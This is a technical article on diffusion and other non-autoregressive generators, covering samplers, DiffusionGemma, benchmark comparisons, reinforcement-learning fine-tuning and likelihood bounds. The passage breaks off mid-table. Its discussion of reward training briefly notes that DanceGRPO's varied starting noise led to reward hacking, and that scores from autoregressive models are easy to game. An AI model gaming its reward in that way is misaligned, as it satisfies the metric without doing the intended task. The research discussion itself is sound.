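# Alignment and interpretability of diffusion models and other non-autoregressive generators

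## How diffusion and other non-autoregressive models generate

A diffusion model generates an image, a recording or a text by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The first successes came with images, in 2019 and 2020, and diffusion now dominates image and video generation. Nearly all large language models are instead autoregressive, which means they generate a sequence one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Several companies have since built diffusion language models. Of these, researchers have studied DiffusionGemma most closely. Google DeepMind released it in June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it.

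Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, has mostly dealt with autoregressive language models. Many of its tools assume that a token doesn't change once the model has produced it, and that researchers can compute the probability the model assigned to it. Diffusion models and other non-autoregressive generators, which produce or revise many parts of an output at once, break these assumptions to varying degrees.

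### Splitting by position and splitting by noise level

An autoregressive model splits the probability of a sequence x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into a product over positions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Autoregressive models split the probability of a text exactly into one factor per token. Learning each factor is the same kind of problem, predicting a token from the ones before it, so a single network can learn all of them in parallel from any text. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) attributes the success of large language models to how well this method scales. The drawback is that the network has to run once for every token it generates.

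A diffusion model splits the problem by noise level. Call the pure noise zₖ, the slightly cleaner draft after it zₖ₋₁, and so on down to the finished output x. The model supplies the probability of each draft given the noisier one before it, and the probability of the output is then

p(x) = Σ p(zₖ) · p(zₖ₋₁ | zₖ) · … · p(x | z₁)

The sum runs over every series of drafts that could have led to x. For images, whose values are continuous, it becomes an integral. Each factor covers all positions at once, so the number of network runs depends on how many noise levels the model passes through, not the length of the output.

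### Gaussian diffusion and flow matching

Take an image as a long list of numbers x, either pixel values or a compressed code from which a second network rebuilds the pixels. To make a training example, the developer picks a noise level t between 0 and 1, draws a list ε of random numbers from the normal distribution, and mixes the two:

zₜ = αₜx + σₜε, with αₜ² + σₜ² = 1

As t rises, αₜ falls towards zero and the image disappears into the noise. The network receives zₜ, the noise level and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt. It learns to predict x with the smallest squared error, so its best prediction is an average of the images that could have produced zₜ. When zₜ is almost pure noise, those images vary so much that their average is a blur, and one step is not enough to generate a sharp image.

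Generation reverses the mixing. The model starts from pure noise and predicts a clean image x̂. It then computes the noise implied by x̂ and the current draft zₜ, which is ε̂ = (zₜ − αₜx̂)/σₜ. Finally, it mixes x̂ and ε̂ at a lower noise level s, giving zₛ = αₛx̂ + σₛε̂, and repeats. Suppose one pixel of the draft is 0.5, with αₜ = 0.6 and σₜ = 0.8, and the network predicts a clean value of 0.9. The implied noise is (0.5 − 0.54)/0.8 = −0.05. If the next level has αₛ = 0.8 and σₛ = 0.6, the pixel moves to 0.72 − 0.03 = 0.69, part of the way to the prediction. The next prediction can differ because it is made from a cleaner draft.

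This update is the DDIM sampler. It is deterministic, so the starting noise determines the final image. The older DDPM sampler draws each new draft at random from a normal distribution centered on a point between the current draft and the prediction, so each step has its own probability. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses both samplers for text, with the same equations.

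Flow matching generates samples in much the same way as Gaussian diffusion, but its formulation is simpler. It mixes data x and noise ε along a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t)x + tε, and trains a network to predict the direction along that line, v = ε − x. To generate, the model starts from noise at t = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted direction until t = 0. Because x = zₜ − tv, predicting the direction also gives a prediction of the clean image, and the method differs from Gaussian diffusion mostly in how it defines the mixture and the prediction target. A more recent variant, the flow map, trains a network to cover the whole path in one or a few steps.

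### Noise for text

Gaussian noise suits brightness values because they lie on a continuous scale, where 0.69 falls between 0.5 and 0.9. The tokens in a vocabulary have no such order, so none lies halfway between "cat" and "umbrella". Developers have found three ways around this problem.

Masked diffusion adds noise to text by replacing tokens with a mask token. At noise level t, each token in a training text is masked with probability t, and the network learns to predict the masked tokens from the unmasked ones on both sides. Generation starts from a sequence of masks. In each denoising step, the network runs once over the whole sequence and predicts a token for every masked position, then the model fills in some of those positions and leaves the rest masked. In the basic version, a token never changes after the model has filled it in.

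Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) identify the inability to revise filled-in tokens as a main source of errors. Their *LLaDA2.1*, a model family from the Chinese company Ant Group, allows revision by using two thresholds. The sampler fills a masked position when the probability of the network's top candidate exceeds the first threshold, and overwrites an existing token when the probability of a different candidate exceeds the second. Training includes texts with random wrong tokens so that the network learns to correct tokens as well as fill masked positions. Other samplers use remasking, which returns a doubtful token to the masked state so that the network can predict it again.

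Masking can also generate images non-autoregressively, without Gaussian noise. MaskGIT, which Google researchers published in 2022, represents an image as a grid of discrete tokens, each standing for a small region. It starts from a fully masked grid and predicts every cell, then keeps the most confident predictions and masks the others again. It repeats this for a handful of rounds.

DiffusionGemma uses random tokens as noise. During corruption, each token is either kept or replaced with one drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of about 262,000. Replacement becomes more likely as the noise level rises, until the whole text is random. The random tokens are not marked, so the network has to infer from context which tokens are noise, and it can change any position at any step. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) gives the model's ability to correct its own errors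 throughout generation as the reason for choosing this kind of noise.

The remaining approach keeps Gaussian noise by representing each token as a vector of numbers, called its embedding. It adds noise to the vectors, denoises them as if they were an image, and converts the result back to tokens at the end. In the Sigma models of Yang and colleagues, each embedding has 16 numbers. At every step, the network outputs a probability for each vocabulary entry, and the average of the entries' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, is the predicted clean vector.

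### Why drawing words in parallel goes wrong

Suppose only two outputs are valid, "red sunset" and "blue moon", each with probability 1/2. A perfectly trained network that predicts both positions at once correctly gives "red" and "blue" equal probability in the first position, and "sunset" and "moon" equal probability in the second. If the sampler then draws the two words independently, it produces each of the four combinations a quarter of the time, so half of its outputs are invalid ("red moon" or "blue sunset"). More training cannot remove this error, because it comes from the independent draw and not from the network's predictions.

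An autoregressive model avoids the problem by sampling "red" first and conditioning the next word on it. A diffusion model can do something similar with a second step, in which it keeps "red", returns the other position to noise and predicts again. Now only "sunset" fits.

Whether a sampler can correct a bad pair depends on the kind of noise. A plain masked model that has filled in "red moon" cannot change it. With random-token noise, "red moon" is one word away from each valid pair, so the network again gives even odds at both positions, and a new independent draw is valid half the time. A valid pair tends to stay, since the alternative would require both of its words to be noise. The share of bad pairs therefore falls from a half to about a quarter after the second step and an eighth after the third. Accepting more tokens per step makes a sampler faster but less accurate, because it more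 often draws words independently when they depend on one another.

### How DiffusionGemma fills a canvas

DiffusionGemma refines together a block of 256 token positions called a canvas. Its sampler, which turns the network's predictions into the next draft, starts with 256 random tokens and takes at most 48 denoising steps.

1. The network processes the canvas together with the prompt and any earlier text, and outputs a probability for every vocabulary entry at every position.
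2. The sampler sharpens these probabilities with a temperature below 1, which favours the likelier tokens. The temperature is on a schedule from 0.8 at the first step down towards 0.4 at the last.
3. It draws a candidate token for each position.
4. It ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a single token has all the probability, and accepts candidates from the most certain position upwards until it has used up a budget of 0.1.
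5. It fills every other position with a fresh random token.

The budget addresses the two-word problem by limiting how much information is lost when the sampler draws tokens independently. The lost information is what the tokens carry about each other, and it can never exceed the sum of their entropies excluding the largest. DiffusionGemma's sampler accepts tokens as long as this sum stays within 0.1. An even choice between two words has an entropy of about 0.69, so in the example the sampler would accept one word and replace the other with a random token. The next step might start from "red carrot". A random draw would produce "red" only once in 262,000 times, so the network can be nearly certain that the second word should be "sunset".

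At every step, the sampler redraws and reranks all 256 positions, so an accepted token stays only if it is accepted again, and a position that has become uncertain returns to noise. This serves the same purpose as remasking, which the model can't do because it has no masks.

The process usually ends well before step 48. An adaptive stopping rule halts it once the average entropy across the canvas is at most 0.005 and the most likely token at every position has stayed the same for two consecutive steps. DiffusionGemma takes about 12 steps on average. Grade-school arithmetic problems need about 9 and competitive programming problems about 17, while text in a rigid format, such as a data record copied from the prompt, can take only two or three. Low entropy does not guarantee good text. An earlier checkpoint, run with only 48 steps, often produced loops of repeated words with such high confidence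 that the stopping rule ended the process early. Further training with rewards removed most of these loops, but the released model still occasionally repeats words.

With self-conditioning, the network receives its own previous predictions at each step, as one vector per position, as well as the current draft. Dieleman notes that without these predictions, each step starts from the draft alone and may repeat work the network has just done. The vector can hold information about several possible tokens at a position, while the draft records only one. In the example, after the sampler has replaced the second word with "carrot", the vector at that position still reflects the even odds between "sunset" and "moon". Self-conditioning improves continuous text diffusion so much that almost every such model uses it, though Dieleman considers the reasons still unclear. It has helped much less with images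 and sound.

DiffusionGemma generates longer texts one block, or canvas, at a time. When a canvas is finished, the model adds it to the stored context, where it stays fixed, and starts the next from new random tokens. The model is therefore autoregressive between canvases and non-autoregressive within them. Its answers on a set of seven benchmarks average 4,000 tokens, or about 16 canvases. Earlier blocks don't have to stay fixed in every model. LLaDA 2.1 has an optional mode that edits them in light of later ones, though this makes generation somewhat slower.

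### Diffusion language models in late 2026

*Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) describes a sizable gap in log-likelihood, the standard measure of language modelling, with diffusion models behind autoregressive models of equal size. The gap has since narrowed, and the appeal of newer diffusion models is their speed. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, the autoregressive model Google DeepMind built it from, and with three other diffusion models: Inception's Mercury 2, LLaDA 2.1 Flash, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion.

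| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, token by token | DiffusionGemma, denoising | Mercury 2 | LLaDA 2.1 Flash | Nemotron Diffusion 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 91.7 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 68.7 | 47.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 39.4 | 28.6 |
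| Tokens per network pass | 1.4 | 1.0 | 19.7 | not known | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 204 | 1,479 | 600 | 375 | 49 |

DiffusionGemma generates almost five times as fast as Gemma 4, even though Gemma 4 here uses a small drafting module that proposes several tokens at a time for it to check. When an autoregressive model serves one user, its processor spends most of its time waiting for the model's weights to load from memory. A pass over 256 positions uses that idle capacity and takes only about three times as long as a pass for one token. The advantage shrinks as more users share the hardware, and at around 32 or more simultaneous requests, the autoregressive model has higher total output. The speeds in the other columns are harder to compare because the developers ran LLaDA on eight newer chips and accessed Mercury through its public interface.

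DiffusionGemma allows an unusually direct test of how much of its quality gap with Gemma 4 comes from denoising, because the same weights can also generate token by token. On AIME, the converted model scores about 4 points below Gemma 4 when it runs autoregressively, and another 15 points lower when it denoises. On LiveCodeBench, the conversion accounts for more of the loss, at nearly 6 points, compared with about 2 for denoising. This comparison does not fully separate the effect of denoising, because training also pushed DiffusionGemma towards few steps and short answers. Its answers average 4,001 tokens, against 7,207 for Gemma 4, which leaves less room for written reasoning. The developers also attribute part of the gap to a short training run that reused settings made for an autoregressive model.

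LLaDA's benchmark scores should be read with some caution. Google's comparison gives LLaDA 2.1 Flash 45 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, while Bie and colleagues report 89 percent in the same fast mode on GSM-Plus, a harder set derived from it. A difference that large probably reflects a problem with the test set-up rather than a weakness in arithmetic. In Ant Group's own tests on 33 benchmarks, LLaDA 2.1 Flash averages 72.3 in its fast mode and 73.5 in its careful mode. Of the two autoregressive models compared, Qwen3-30B averages 73.1 and Ant's Ling-flash-2.0 averages 71.5. These results suggest that the gap with autoregressive models has closed, though both of those models date from 2025.

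Inception released Mercury 2's successor, Mercury 3, on 19 October 2026. It is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and produces 1,068 tokens per second. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are OpenAI's and Anthropic's small, fast models rather than their strongest, at four to eight times their speed. Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, made the milder claim that it is "comparable" in an interview quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Inception's Mercury 3*. By either account, diffusion has caught up with autoregression among fast, cheap models.

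Researchers have also returned to continuous diffusion over embeddings. It was popular in 2022, but research on it nearly stopped after a 2023 study found one such model 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive equivalent. Dieleman attributes the revival mainly to the problem of drawing tokens in parallel. A discrete model that generates text in one step draws all its tokens independently. A continuous model can, at least in principle, map half of all starting noises to "red sunset" and the other half to "blue moon", and so pair the words correctly in a single step.

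Sigma, which NVIDIA and two universities published in October 2026 in sizes of 3 and 8 billion parameters, is the first large test of this idea. After training to shorten its denoising, it produces 8 tokens per pass on mathematics and 4 on code with negligible loss of accuracy. Yang, Guo and colleagues report in *Nemotron-Labs-Sigma* that it outscored both masked and autoregressive models of the same architecture on standard mathematics and coding tests. After instruction fine-tuning, its average score is level with that of NVIDIA's masked models. Sigma can also draft blocks of text for its own autoregressive mode, which checks each block and keeps only what it would have generated itself. For alignment and monitoring, the output of that set-up is therefore autoregressive.

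### Four properties that matter for alignment

Some diffusion models can revise tokens they have already generated. Google's developers asked Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², giving the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 began with −1, which is wrong, and had to append a correction after working through the calculation. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to the correct −25 as it generated the reasoning below. Plain masked diffusion cannot revise tokens this way, so the ability depends on the noise and the sampler.

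A diffusion model also works on many positions per step, as do all the designs above. Reading a half-finished canvas from left to right therefore doesn't follow the order in which the model determined its contents.

A diffusion model may pass vectors from one step to the next along with the draft, as in self-conditioning. Autoregressive models reuse stored vectors too, but anyone with the model and the text so far can recompute them. The vectors in self-conditioning depend on earlier drafts, so the model and the current draft are not enough to recompute them. Developers add self-conditioning to improve performance, and a diffusion model can run without it.

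A diffusion model gives no exact probability for a finished text, whereas an autoregressive model's probability is the product of its conditional probabilities. For DiffusionGemma, one would have to sum over all possible series of drafts, with 262,000^256 possible canvases at every step. Developers instead use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the true log-probability. Bie and colleagues, for example, use it to train LLaDA 2.1 with rewards. Because of the same difficulty, many papers rate a diffusion model's text by the probability that an autoregressive model gives it. Dieleman warns that such scores reflect the autoregressive model's errors and are easy to game.

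## Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Developers often train a finished generator further with reinforcement learning. The model generates outputs, a reward function gives each one a score, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The standard methods need the exact probability of each output, which a diffusion model doesn't give. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which avoids this problem by treating each denoising step as a decision with its own probability. Newer algorithms have largely replaced DDPO, but they still treat denoising as a sequence of decisions.

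### The denoising MDP

This describes a Markov decision process (MDP), a formal model of sequential choice. Suppose generation takes k steps, from pure noise zₖ to the finished image x = z₀.

- The state is the prompt c, the step number i and the current draft zᵢ.
- The action is the next draft, zᵢ₋₁.
- The transition is automatic, since the chosen draft becomes the current one.
- The reward is r(x, c) for the finished image and zero at every earlier step.

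The model's policy, meaning the probability it gives each action, is p(zᵢ₋₁ | zᵢ, c). The probability of a whole run is therefore

P(run) = p(zₖ) · p(zₖ₋₁ | zₖ, c) · … · p(x | z₁, c)

Training should raise the average reward J, which is the sum of P(run) · r(x, c) over all possible runs. A change in the network's parameters changes only the factor P(run), and the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P. The gradient of J is then itself an average over runs:

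∇J = E[ r(x, c) · Σᵢ ∇log p(zᵢ₋₁ | zᵢ, c) ]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per step. The term for the starting noise drops out because the network does not affect which noise the sampler draws. To estimate the average, the developer generates a batch of images, scores them, and weights each step's gradient by the score of the resulting image.

Each term is easy to compute if the sampler adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step. The next draft then follows a normal distribution, whose mean μ comes from the network and whose variance σ² the developer has fixed:

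log p(zᵢ₋₁ | zᵢ, c) = −‖zᵢ₋₁ − μ‖² / 2σ² + constant

Suppose the sampler drew 0.75 for a pixel whose distribution has a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the image scores well, training moves the mean towards 0.75. Raising the mean to 0.70 makes that draw about 6 percent more likely.

The probability of the finished image has no such formula, because it is an integral over every series of drafts that could have led to that image. Reward-weighted regression, an older approach, treats all of denoising as one action and so needs this probability. In its place it uses the ordinary denoising loss, which only bounds the probability. Black and colleagues found that DDPO worked considerably better than this approach. DDPO also needs only a number from the reward, so they could train Stable Diffusion to produce images with small JPEG files, or images that a second model would describe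 in words close to the prompt.

### Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

Current methods mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from language models. It generates a group of outputs for the same prompt and replaces each reward by an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 become advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training favours the first output and discourages the last. For each step of each image, GRPO then computes the ratio ρ between the new model's probability for that step and the probability under the model that generated it. It maximizes the average of

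min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL

Clipping keeps updates small. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops increasing once a step is 20 percent more likely than before. The KL penalty, weighted by β, grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the model before reward training.

GRPO doesn't fit flow-matching models directly, because all the randomness in their usual sampler comes from the starting noise, as *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) notes. A deterministic step leaves the model nothing to explore and gives no usable ratio ρ. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore add noise to each step and compensate for it. With v the predicted direction, ε̂ = zₜ + (1 − t)v the implied noise, Δ the step size and ξ a fresh draw from the normal distribution, the next draft is

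zₜ − (v + g²ε̂/2t)·Δ + g·√Δ·ξ

The step removes more of the predicted noise than usual and replaces it with fresh noise. With small steps, the drafts at each noise level keep the distribution they had under the deterministic sampler, whatever the value of g. Each step is Gaussian, so its probability can be computed exactly. The KL penalty for a step is the squared distance between the two models' means, divided by twice the variance.

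Flow-GRPO generates its training images in 10 steps and returns to the usual 40 after training. The rougher images are good enough to learn from. Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63 to 95 percent on GenEval, a benchmark whose prompts specify the number, colour and position of objects. The reward was the benchmark's own automatic check, applied to different prompts. Training with a reward for legible text raised text-rendering accuracy from 59 to 92 percent.

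*DanceGRPO* (2025) uses the same construction for images and video, but drops the KL penalty because it made little difference. It also gives all outputs in a group the same starting noise, because different noises made video training unstable and led to reward hacking. In *VGGRPO*, An, Kupyn and colleagues (2026) applied the MDP to video with rewards for smooth camera motion and consistent 3D geometry. They compute both rewards from the video's compressed code, so they don't have to convert every sample to pixels.

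### The same method for discrete tokens

A step of text diffusion can have an exact probability even though it isn't Gaussian. *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang et al., 2026) derives this probability for discrete flow models, a broad family that includes masked diffusion. In each step, the network gives a probability to every possible clean token at every position, and the sampler draws one candidate per position. A fixed rule then determines how likely the position is to change, given its current token and the candidate. Averaging the rule's probabilities over the possible candidates gives the probability of the position's next token. The positions change independently given the current draft, so the probability of the whole step is the product over positions.

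In masked diffusion, suppose the rule fills each masked position with probability 0.25 in the current step, and the network gives "red" a probability of 0.5. The position becomes "red" with probability 0.125 and stays masked with probability 0.75. If training raises the network's probability for "red" to 0.6, the probability that the position becomes "red" rises to 0.15, so ρ is 1.2. The probability that it stays masked doesn't change, so a position that stays masked contributes nothing to the gradient.

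Wan and colleagues trained FUDOKI, a discrete flow model that handles both images and text. Its accuracy rose from 61 to 93 percent on GenEval, close to Flow-GRPO's result with a continuous model, and from 75.1 to 81.1 percent on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures. Most reward-training methods for diffusion language models have instead estimated the probability of the finished text, often with the ELBO.

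### How the decisions differ from token-by-token ones

| | Writing token by token | Denoising an image | Denoising a text canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | One token | A new value for every number in the image | A token for every position, 256 in DiffusionGemma |
| Decisions per output | One per token, or about 7,200 for Gemma 4's average benchmark answer | 10 in Flow-GRPO's training, 40 afterwards | About 12 per canvas in DiffusionGemma, or 190 for its average benchmark answer |
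| Can a later action undo an earlier one? | No | Yes, though late steps mostly change details | Yes with random-token noise, no with plain masking |
| What a reward model can score part-way | The finished beginning of the text | A rough prediction of the whole image | A rough prediction of the whole canvas |

Denoising involves far fewer but much larger decisions than generating one token at a time, and this affects clipping. If training makes the chosen token at each of 256 positions 0.1 percent likelier, the probability ratio for the whole step is 1.001²⁵⁶, or about 1.29, which exceeds a clipping limit of 1.2. Wan and colleagues avoid this by clipping the geometric mean of the ratios across positions. Language models trained with GRPO normally have a separate ratio for each token, so the problem doesn't arise in this form.

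At any denoising step, a reward model can score the diffusion model's prediction of the complete, clean output. Early predictions are poor, though, because images are still blurry and the tokens of a text may not fit together. When an autoregressive model has written half a text, a checker can find an error in the first lines with certainty, but it can't predict how the text will end.

The state in a Markov decision process must contain everything that affects the next action. A developer who trains DiffusionGemma this way would therefore have to store the self-conditioning vectors with each draft or switch self-conditioning off.

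### One reward for many steps

DDPO, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO all apply the final reward, or the advantage computed from it, to every denoising step. If an early step gives a car the wrong colour and a later step repaints it, the finished image scores well, and training makes both the mistake and the correction more likely.

The gradient derived above multiplies every step by the final reward and is correct on average, although some papers describe this as an error in the method. In other runs the wrong colour survives, the image scores poorly, and the same early step becomes less likely. If an action makes no difference to the reward, its updates cancel out. The updates vary randomly, so training needs many images before the useful part of the signal stands out. GRPO for language models has the same problem because it usually copies one reward to thousands of tokens. Denoising offers a possible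 remedy, because the predictions of the finished image can show which steps helped.

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) uses these predictions to reward each step by the change in the predicted image's score. The changes add up to the total improvement from the first prediction to the final image. In the paper's tests, the score often fell at one step and recovered later, even in runs that ended well. The method learned faster than Flow-GRPO with every reward tested and reached a higher final score in three of four settings. The gain in quality was modest. After training on PickScore, a model of human preferences between images, GenEval accuracy was 71 percent, compared with 68 percent for Flow-GRPO. Without guidance during sampling, both scored 60 percent.

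This form of credit is greedy, so a step that lowers the score now but makes a better image possible later counts as bad. Savani and colleagues point to a proof that greedy training comes close to the optimum if the reward has diminishing returns, but they haven't verified that their rewards meet this condition. They also tried giving steps partial credit for later gains, but purely greedy credit worked best.

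A second approach leaves some steps out of training. AdaScope, which Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Do Less, Achieve More*, skips the early steps, where the image has little structure, and the late ones, where the predicted image's reward has levelled off. Training begins once the match between the predicted image and the prompt stops fluctuating, and on average it covers steps 5 to 32. Added to four existing methods, AdaScope cut the time needed to reach a PickScore of 22 by 43 to 59 percent. With DDPO, the time fell from 13.2 hours to 5.4, and the images' diversity score rose from 0.62 to 0.68. The other quality measures mostly improved or stayed level, but adding AdaScope to a method called D3PO when training for aesthetic quality lowered a separate measure of human preference from 0.89 to 0.76.

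AdaScope's choice of steps seems to conflict with Savani and colleagues' finding that the earliest steps gave the largest improvements. Step length may explain part of the difference. Savani and colleagues denoise in 10 steps, while AdaScope's tests used at least 40, so the five steps AdaScope skips correspond to roughly the first of theirs. AdaScope also uses a single network prediction of the clean image, while Savani and colleagues denoise each draft in five quick steps before scoring it, having found that predictions from three or fewer were too noisy. Early steps may therefore look useless partly because a single prediction is a crude way to judge them.

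Stage-guided per-step optimization (SGPO) keeps all the steps but changes what each is rewarded for. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, divide denoising into three stages:

1. Early steps earn a reward for moving away from the starting noise.
2. Middle steps earn the real reward, plus a bonus for changing the predicted image when the change improves its match with the prompt.
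3. Late steps lose reward as the predicted image departs from the original model's image for the same prompt.

The paper compares several methods, each trained to an aesthetic score of about 6. Fréchet distance measures how far a set of images is from a reference set, so lower is better. SGPO, built on DDPO, had a distance of 49, against 95 for DDPO alone. Its diversity score was 0.653, against 0.601 for DDPO and 0.646 for the model before training. SGPO stopped at a slightly lower aesthetic score than DDPO, 5.97 instead of 6.00, but that difference is too small to explain such a gap. The paper reports an average quality gain of 26.7 percent.

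It is harder to say how much of this comes from better credit assignment, because the early and late rewards are also new objectives. The late reward keeps the model close to the original, much as a KL penalty does. In tests of the separate parts, the middle-stage reward alone cut the time to reach a PickScore target from 10.4 hours to 9.0, and adding the early reward cut it to 6.8. Adding the late reward to both cut it only slightly further, to 6.6 hours, but improved the match between image and prompt. The late reward's benefit therefore looks more like regularization than better credit assignment.

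### What the KL penalty aims for

A KL penalty has a definite target. Let p_ref be the reference model's distribution over finished outputs for a given prompt. Training with the penalty maximizes

E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Written out, this is the average under p of r(x) − β·log(p(x)/p_ref(x)). Now define a new distribution

p\*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p\* turns the objective into β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p\*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is largest, at zero, when p equals p\*. The optimum is therefore the reference distribution with each output reweighted by exp(r/β).

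Under p\*, the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities is their ratio under the reference times exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that training should therefore preserve the relative frequency of two images with equal rewards, even when the reference almost never produces one of them. Any error in the reward also passes directly into p\*.

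### When the starting noise gets in the way

Autoregressive training can reach this target because every random choice the model makes is a token in the output. The KL penalties for the separate tokens therefore add up, on average, to the penalty for the whole text. In a diffusion model, one random choice, the starting noise or seed, is outside the model's control. Step-by-step penalties compare the new model with the reference for the same seed, as though the seed were part of the prompt.

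Suppose there are only two seeds, equally likely. Seed A gives a good image with probability 0.9 and seed B with probability 0.1, so half of all images are good. Let exp(r/β) be 9 for good images and 1 for others. The target is then

(0.5 × 9) / (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.90

Training with step-by-step penalties instead finds the optimum for each seed:

- Seed A: (0.9 × 9) / (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.988
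- Seed B: (0.1 × 9) / (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.50

The sampler still draws the seeds equally often, so the share of good images is about 0.74, well short of 0.90. Reaching the target this way would require drawing seed A 82 percent of the time, but the network cannot change how often the sampler draws each seed. The network could raise B's share of good images further, but the penalty would then exceed the gain in reward, because the penalty measures how far B's outputs have moved from their original distribution and does not account for what A contributes.

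*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the initial value function bias. In the extreme case of a deterministic sampler, the seed fully determines the image. Any change to the image then carries an infinite penalty, so training with the penalty has no effect and the share of good images stays at one half.

One remedy is to train a second model that chooses the seeds. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues propose a simpler one, which is to add so much noise during training that the final image no longer depends on the seed. Both seeds in the example then give good images half the time, and adjusting each separately gives 0.90. They call this a memoryless noise schedule. For flow matching, it sets the added noise g in the update above to

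g² = 2t/(1 − t)

The memoryless schedule adds a lot of noise at the start, when the draft is almost pure noise, and the amount falls to zero as the image becomes clean. The DDPM sampler is memoryless in the limit of many small steps, but DDIM and flow matching without added noise are not. The developer needs the schedule only during training and can use a deterministic sampler afterwards. In a one-dimensional test, training with constant noise gave a visibly wrong distribution, while training with the memoryless schedule reproduced the target.

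The same paper introduces a training algorithm, also called Adjoint Matching. It computes how the reward would change with each part of the finished image, carries this signal back through the denoising steps of the original model, and trains the network to shift each step accordingly. The reward must be differentiable, which DDPO and GRPO don't require. A follow-up, *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026), extends the loss to other noise schedules, but training is still guaranteed to reach p\* only with the memoryless schedule.

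Flow-GRPO's noise follows the same curve at a lower level. In the setting that Savani and colleagues take from it, g is 0.7·√(t/(1 − t)), half the memoryless value, and training uses only 10 steps. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and can't be used to estimate how far the result is from p\*. If a group shares one seed, as in DanceGRPO, training also can't take into account differences in image quality between seeds. But DanceGRPO has no KL penalty, so it has no target p\*, because the reward alone pushes every seed towards the highest-scoring images.

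In text diffusion, the size of the bias depends on the kind of noise. A masked model always starts from the same row of masks, so all the randomness comes from its sampling steps and the bias disappears. DiffusionGemma's random starting tokens could in principle act as a seed, but its sampler keeps replacing the tokens it doesn't accept, so most of their influence should fade quickly.

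## Training with rewards when output probabilities cannot be computed

Reward training for diffusion language models usually treats the whole finished text x as a single action in response to the prompt c, so the gradient of the average reward is

∇J = E[ r(x, c) · ∇log p(x | c) ]

An autoregressive model can compute log p(x | c) exactly. A diffusion language model would have to sum over every series of drafts that could have led to x, which is infeasible, so training needs a substitute for this quantity.

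Developers could instead use the probabilities of the recorded drafts, as in the denoising MDP. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, point out that each update then takes a lot of computation, because the gradient has to accumulate over every denoising step. Estimating the probability of the finished text takes only a few passes, often as few as four.

### Estimating the probability by masking tokens

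The usual substitute is the ELBO. For a masked diffusion model and an answer of n tokens, the developer draws a number m between 1 and n, masks m random positions, and runs the network once. The estimate is

(n/m) · Σ log p(xᵢ | unmasked tokens, c)

with the sum over the masked positions. The ELBO is the average of this quantity over all possible maskings. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, note that fixing the number of masked tokens makes the estimate less noisy than masking each token independently.

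Suppose the network gives each word of "red moon", the invalid output from the earlier example, a probability of 0.4 when both words are masked and 0.5 when the other word is visible. Masking both words gives log 0.4 + log 0.4 = −1.83, and masking one gives 2 · log 0.5 = −1.39. Each case occurs half the time, so the ELBO is −1.61, which is the logarithm of 0.2.

A sampler that fills in one word at a time in random order can start with either word of "red moon". Each order produces the phrase with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the true probability is also 0.2 and the bound is exact. With this sampler, the ELBO is the average of the log-probabilities for each order, while the true log-probability is the logarithm of the average probability. The two are equal only if every order gives the same probability.

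*When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) derives a general expression for the gap between the ELBO and a text's log-likelihood. It is the KL divergence between the distribution over generation paths that the ELBO assumes and the model's own distribution over the paths leading to that text. According to *DiPOD* (2026), the gap closes for a perfectly trained model, but only under idealized assumptions.

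### Lowering a lower bound

Training lowers the estimated probability of an answer that has a negative advantage. Suppose an update meant to penalize "red moon" changes the network as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "red" when both words are masked | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "moon" when both words are masked | 0.4 | 0.1 |
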